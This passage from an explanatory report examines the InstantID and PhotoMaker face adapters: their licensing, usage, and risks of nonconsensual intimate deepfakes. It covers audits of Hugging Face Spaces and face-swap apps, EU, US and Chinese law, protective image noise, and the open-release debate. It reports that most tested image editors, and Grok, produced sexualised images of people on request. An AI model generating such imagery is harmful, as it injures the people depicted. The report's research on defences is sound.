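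Another user replied that the team had released only its own work and left people to download antelopev2 separately. The user argued that InsightFace can control who distributes its model, but perhaps not what others train on the numbers it produces, much as artists cannot stop companies training on their pictures just by attaching a licence. The user suspected that the community had borrowed the idea of inherited restrictions from open-source code without any legal basis, and thought the clone might well be lawful.

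The InstantX team sided with ostris: "We agree, we plan to train on other face encoders that support commercial license." Several people later asked about that version in the thread and got no answer.

Neither user cited a ruling on the point, but it matters less to anyone running InstantID than the argument suggests, because the tool needs antelopev2 every time it processes a new face, and nobody in the thread disputed that antelopev2 itself is restricted. The restriction concerns money. It doesn't require the consent of the person in the photo, and it is unlikely to deter someone making pictures anonymously at home. Against misuse of a person's likeness, the developers offer only a disclaimer like PhotoMaker's. They also warn the public about an unauthorised website that uses InstantID's name, citing privacy and subscription fraud.

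### Use, mostly through other people's apps

Interest in the original InstantID project had largely levelled off by June 2026. Wang and colleagues' GitHub repository had 11,817 stars, which are users' bookmarks, in September 2025. By June 2026, according to OpenTrain, it had 11,954, and the code had not changed since July 2024.

Runs on Replicate followed the same pattern. A user, zsxkib, uploaded a copy of InstantID there as *instant-id*. It had 1.1 million runs by March 2025, each costing about 1.4 cents and taking up to 15 seconds. The rounded total was still 1.1 million in May 2026, so the copy had gained fewer than 100,000 runs in over a year. Its total is far below PhotoMaker's total on Replicate.

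Much more of the traffic went through Face-to-many, an app that turns a photo of a face into a 3D character, an emoji, pixel art, a video-game figure, claymation or a toy. SourcePulse's *cog-face-to-many* describes the app's workflow as using InstantID to preserve the person's identity. A bug report listed in Ecosyste.ms' *fofr/cog-face-to-many issues and pull requests* supports this, since the missing file it reports is antelopev2.

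By July 2025, the page for fofr's *face-to-many* app showed 14.1 million runs, nearly 13 times as many as zsxkib's copy of InstantID. These run counts have the same limits as PhotoMaker's, but the largest documented use of InstantID is turning faces into cartoons and toys rather than making realistic photographs.

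## Misuse of people's likenesses after open release

In January 2024, within days of InstantID's release, the AI consultant Reuven Cohen told VentureBeat that it would foster a flood of deepfake tools in time for that year's election. On LinkedIn he wrote "So long, LoRA" and called InstantID "deep fakes on steroids". He reasoned that nobody would bother to train a LoRA file for each person when a single photo gave a consistent likeness at once. He also said InstantID needed no graphics processor, which is true only for people who use a hosted copy.

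The developers of both tools addressed this risk only with disclaimers that leave users to obey the law. These disclaimers have little force once the weights are public. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that terms of use are effectively unenforceable for a model that anyone can download.

### LoRAs kept multiplying

Cohen was wrong about LoRA, at least for the first year. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14,908,183 downloads since November 2022, and 80% of these models were tagged as LoRAs. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open image generator, and reached almost 2,400 in December, eleven months after InstantID appeared.

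Flux probably explains part of this. The original InstantID and PhotoMaker adapters were built for SDXL and don't work with Flux, so people who wanted a particular face from the newer generator had to train a LoRA or wait for another adapter. Adapters and LoRAs can also be used together. Wang and colleagues list LoRA compatibility among InstantID's strengths, since a user can take the face from a photo and the style from a LoRA.

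Of the 2,083 likeness models the Oxford team labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Those models came from a separate search of Civitai and Hugging Face for Stable Diffusion and Flux variants, so the percentage may not hold exactly for the larger set. But 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women. Some targets were barely public figures. 1,165 models carried an Instagram tag, and one person with such a tag had fewer than 10,000 followers.

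The evidence on sexual use is less direct. About 5,000 of the models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images with the models, and nobody knows what the downloaders made.

InstantID and PhotoMaker don't produce a separate file for each person, so this count doesn't capture their use. The Oxford figures show that LoRAs were widespread, but they can't show whether people also used tuning-free tools on a large scale.

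### What people ask image editors to do

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, studied users' requests instead of files. They work for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. Their study covered Hugging Face "Spaces", free demos that run a model in the browser. They set up their own image-editing Spaces and logged what users typed for a week. The Spaces answered every request with an error message and produced no images.

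They collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted them, and the team checked part of its work by hand. The model classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of those, 83% (roughly 650) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of all requests.

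Bouchaud and Semenzin overstate their case when they call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their demos for sexual use. People whom stricter services turn away may gather on sites like this one, so the share can't be extended to image editing in general. Every request failed, so some users probably reworded theirs and tried again, and the team logged no accounts that would show how many people were involved. The team also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

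The team also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 generative tasks. Only 3% of the audited Spaces had code to screen the output, and none screened the prompt or the uploaded picture. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models complied with a plain instruction to undress an AI-generated person.

The requests went to current image editors, not to InstantID or PhotoMaker. An editor changes the photo it receives and can keep the pose, the body and the room. InstantID and PhotoMaker generate a new picture around a face, so they are poorly suited to undressing the person in a particular photo. Still, the audit supports part of Cohen's warning. He expected one photo and no training to be enough, and it was enough for the people sending these requests, or would have been if the demos had worked. As in PhotoMaker's tests, the person in the photo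 didn't have to be famous.

Abusers can also use phone apps. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, found 420 face-swap apps in the Apple and Google stores and tested the 155 that let users combine any two pictures. They tried to put AI-generated faces onto AI-generated nude bodies, and 70% of the apps had no technical barrier that prevented it (80% on Apple's store, 59% on Google's). None of the apps described itself as a tool for making nudes. Face swapping pastes a face into an existing picture, so the audit doesn't measure InstantID or PhotoMaker, but it shows that abusers need little effort or equipment even without them.

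### No documented case

None of these researchers traced a victim's picture to InstantID or PhotoMaker, and a simple web search for abuse committed with InstantID finds no cases. This is weak evidence that such abuse is rare, because the record would probably look the same if it were common.

A finished picture doesn't normally reveal which adapter produced the face. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found eight women depicted in manipulated sexual imagery that was still online, and 22 members on pages that showed their biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing app. Such a search can identify victims and websites, but not the software used to make a picture. App makers don't have to disclose which software they use, and the link between Face-to-many and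 InstantID is known only because the app's code is public. When someone runs the software on their own computer, there is no log that an outsider could inspect.

The lack of a record isn't evidence of hidden abuse either. People who want to make intimate images have had easier options, including the editors and face-swap apps above. In December 2025, users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 an hour. Counting the apps built on them, both InstantID and PhotoMaker have been run millions of times without any check on consent, so some misuse is almost certain, though the amount could be small or large.

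### Which remedies reach a tool that leaves no file

Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The malicious technical ecosystem*, argue that current technical governance fails to regulate the tools that people use to make intimate fakes of adults. For InstantID and PhotoMaker, it matters whether a remedy relies on a file labeled with the victim's name or on an intermediary company.

Hosting sites can remove models trained on a particular person, but this does not stop someone from using a general adapter with a photo of that person. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people, according to a note added to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). That would take down every model in the Oxford count. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, though the Oxford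 team still found almost 200 likeness models there in December 2024. Removal makes LoRAs harder to find, though Kamachee and colleagues describe a website that exists to preserve what Civitai takes down. Removal may also make adapters more attractive to people who can no longer find a ready-made LoRA.

Hosts can moderate demos without a named file. The usual method is to run each generated picture through a classifier and withhold it if the classifier detects explicit content. This works whether the face came from a LoRA, InstantID or an editor. Hosts could also test the demos. In an August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the team described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce intimate images, and said it had identified Spaces that could. This looks like the most practical remedy for hosted copies of the two tools. However, it only works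 on the host's servers, since anyone who runs the software at home can delete the classifier. A nudity filter also misses clothed fakes, such as a picture of a politician in handcuffs.

#### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers those who supply a system in two cases:

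1. Making such images is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Neither case requires a separate file for each victim. Only the second could apply to InstantID and PhotoMaker, because they weren't made for intimate images. Their makers offer disclaimers rather than technical safeguards, which counts against them. But both tools are adapters that can't generate images without a base model, and the user chooses that model. It is unclear whether replacing SDXL with a hobbyist's explicit variant is a "significant technical modification". On correcting misuse, the regulation's preamble also allows for how a system was released, including as open source, so authorities may expect less of a team that no longer controls its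 software. They could act far more easily against a website that combined InstantID with an explicit base model.

The ban on use applies when a "deployer" uses a system for the purpose of making such images. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so it may not cover a man who makes pictures of a colleague at home. Criminal law may still apply to him. Bouchaud and Semenzin cite a 2024 EU directive that requires member states to criminalise making sexual fakes and then releasing them to the public. The new ban does not cover clothed fakes or cartoons.

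Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services. A person who downloads weights from a model-sharing site may use none of these services. Shultz and colleagues had asked in October for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle how far the rules cover such misuse.

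#### American and Chinese rules

The American Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, and Shultz and colleagues note that Britain now has the same deadline. The Act has the advantage of applying whether the image came from InstantID, a LoRA or Photoshop. But the victim has to find the image first, and she may never learn of one that circulates in a private chat. Laws against creating the images are less settled. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that several American states criminalise the creation of intimate fakes without clearly defining the "creator", who could be the user, the app's operator or the model's developer.

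In China, where both teams worked, "deep synthesis" provisions have been in force since January 2023. They require a service that offers face editing to prompt users to inform the person depicted and get that person's separate consent. Because this rule applies when a user submits a face, it suits a tuning-free tool better than a rule about files would. But the provider only has to show the prompt, and a user can click past it. The provisions govern online services in China, so they would apply to a Chinese portrait app built on PhotoMaker but do little about a downloaded copy used abroad. They also cover those who give technical support to such services, though it is unclear whether this includes a research team that publishes weights.

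#### Noise added to photos

Protective noise is the only one of these remedies that could work against someone running the tools alone at home. The person who posts a photo first makes small changes to its pixels, too faint to notice, which cause the generator to misread the face. Song, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *IDProtector*, designed theirs against InstantID, PhotoMaker and two versions of IP-Adapter. They trained a network to add noise that minimises

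Σ αᵢ · cos(eᵢ, eᵢ′)

where eᵢ is the embedding that tool i computes from the original photo, eᵢ′ is the one it computes from the protected photo, cos is their similarity, and αᵢ sets how much each tool counts. For InstantID the target is the face-recognition embedding, and for PhotoMaker it is CLIP's. In the tests, no colour value could change by more than 9 on a scale of 255.

Earlier defences took several minutes per picture. Song and colleagues' network adds the noise in a single pass, so it can feasibly protect a whole album. They tested it on 50 photos from each of two celebrity collections, and report that it protects against all of these tools and still works after resizing and JPEG compression. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) also tests its later defence against PhotoMaker.

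Success against a fixed list of tools is encouraging, but an abuser can choose a tool that isn't on the list, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The defence also has to cover every photo of the person, including those that friends, employers and schools have posted, because InstantID needs only one unprotected picture. Most people already have several online.

### The argument over open release

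Most of the known use of these tools looks harmless, which is the best argument for releasing them openly. People make portraits of themselves, and InstantID's largest documented use turns faces into cartoons and toys. A hosted service could also make these pictures and screen what it produces, so few of these users need the weights. But they would have to send the service photos of their faces. Running the software at home avoids this, a benefit of open release that is hard to replace for people who care about privacy.

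Open release also helps research. It let other teams run and compare InstantID and PhotoMaker, and it let Song and colleagues train their noise against the actual encoders. Developers could instead give access only to vetted researchers, which would preserve much of this benefit but slow the work and exclude people without institutional backing.

Openness also makes outside auditing easier. Bouchaud and Semenzin could check for moderation because they could read the code of the Spaces. Daffalla and colleagues audited closed apps, so they had to install them one at a time and sometimes pay for a subscription, but they showed that auditors don't strictly need open weights. An audit of a closed service can also lead to a repair. X put Grok's undressing function behind a paywall after the scandal, which was inadequate but immediately changed what users could do. The developers of InstantID can't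 make a similar change to copies that people have already downloaded.

Supporters of release can also argue that abusers already have other tools. Kamachee and colleagues, writing about open video generators, reply that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. They compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered its training data and blocked celebrities' names, and they know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off, and versions of it became standard tools for making such images. The two products differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of open release, and Grok shows that a closed model with poor safeguards can also do great damage. Still, the comparison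 makes it hard to believe that obstacles are useless.

Kamachee and colleagues recommend remedies such as filtering explicit pictures out of the training data. These would be less effective for an adapter than for a full generator, because InstantID and PhotoMaker supply the face while the base model supplies the body. The adapters' developers could have offered only a hosted version with a filter, which would have made misuse harder for some users.

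The availability of other tools matters more now than it did when InstantID was released. In January 2024, IP-Adapter already worked from a single photo, but InstantID produced a better likeness, so its release made abusers more capable. As of December 2026, image editors and face-swap apps are widely available, and copies of both adapters can't be recalled. Withdrawing the adapters now would protect few people, but that does little to justify releasing them without safeguards.
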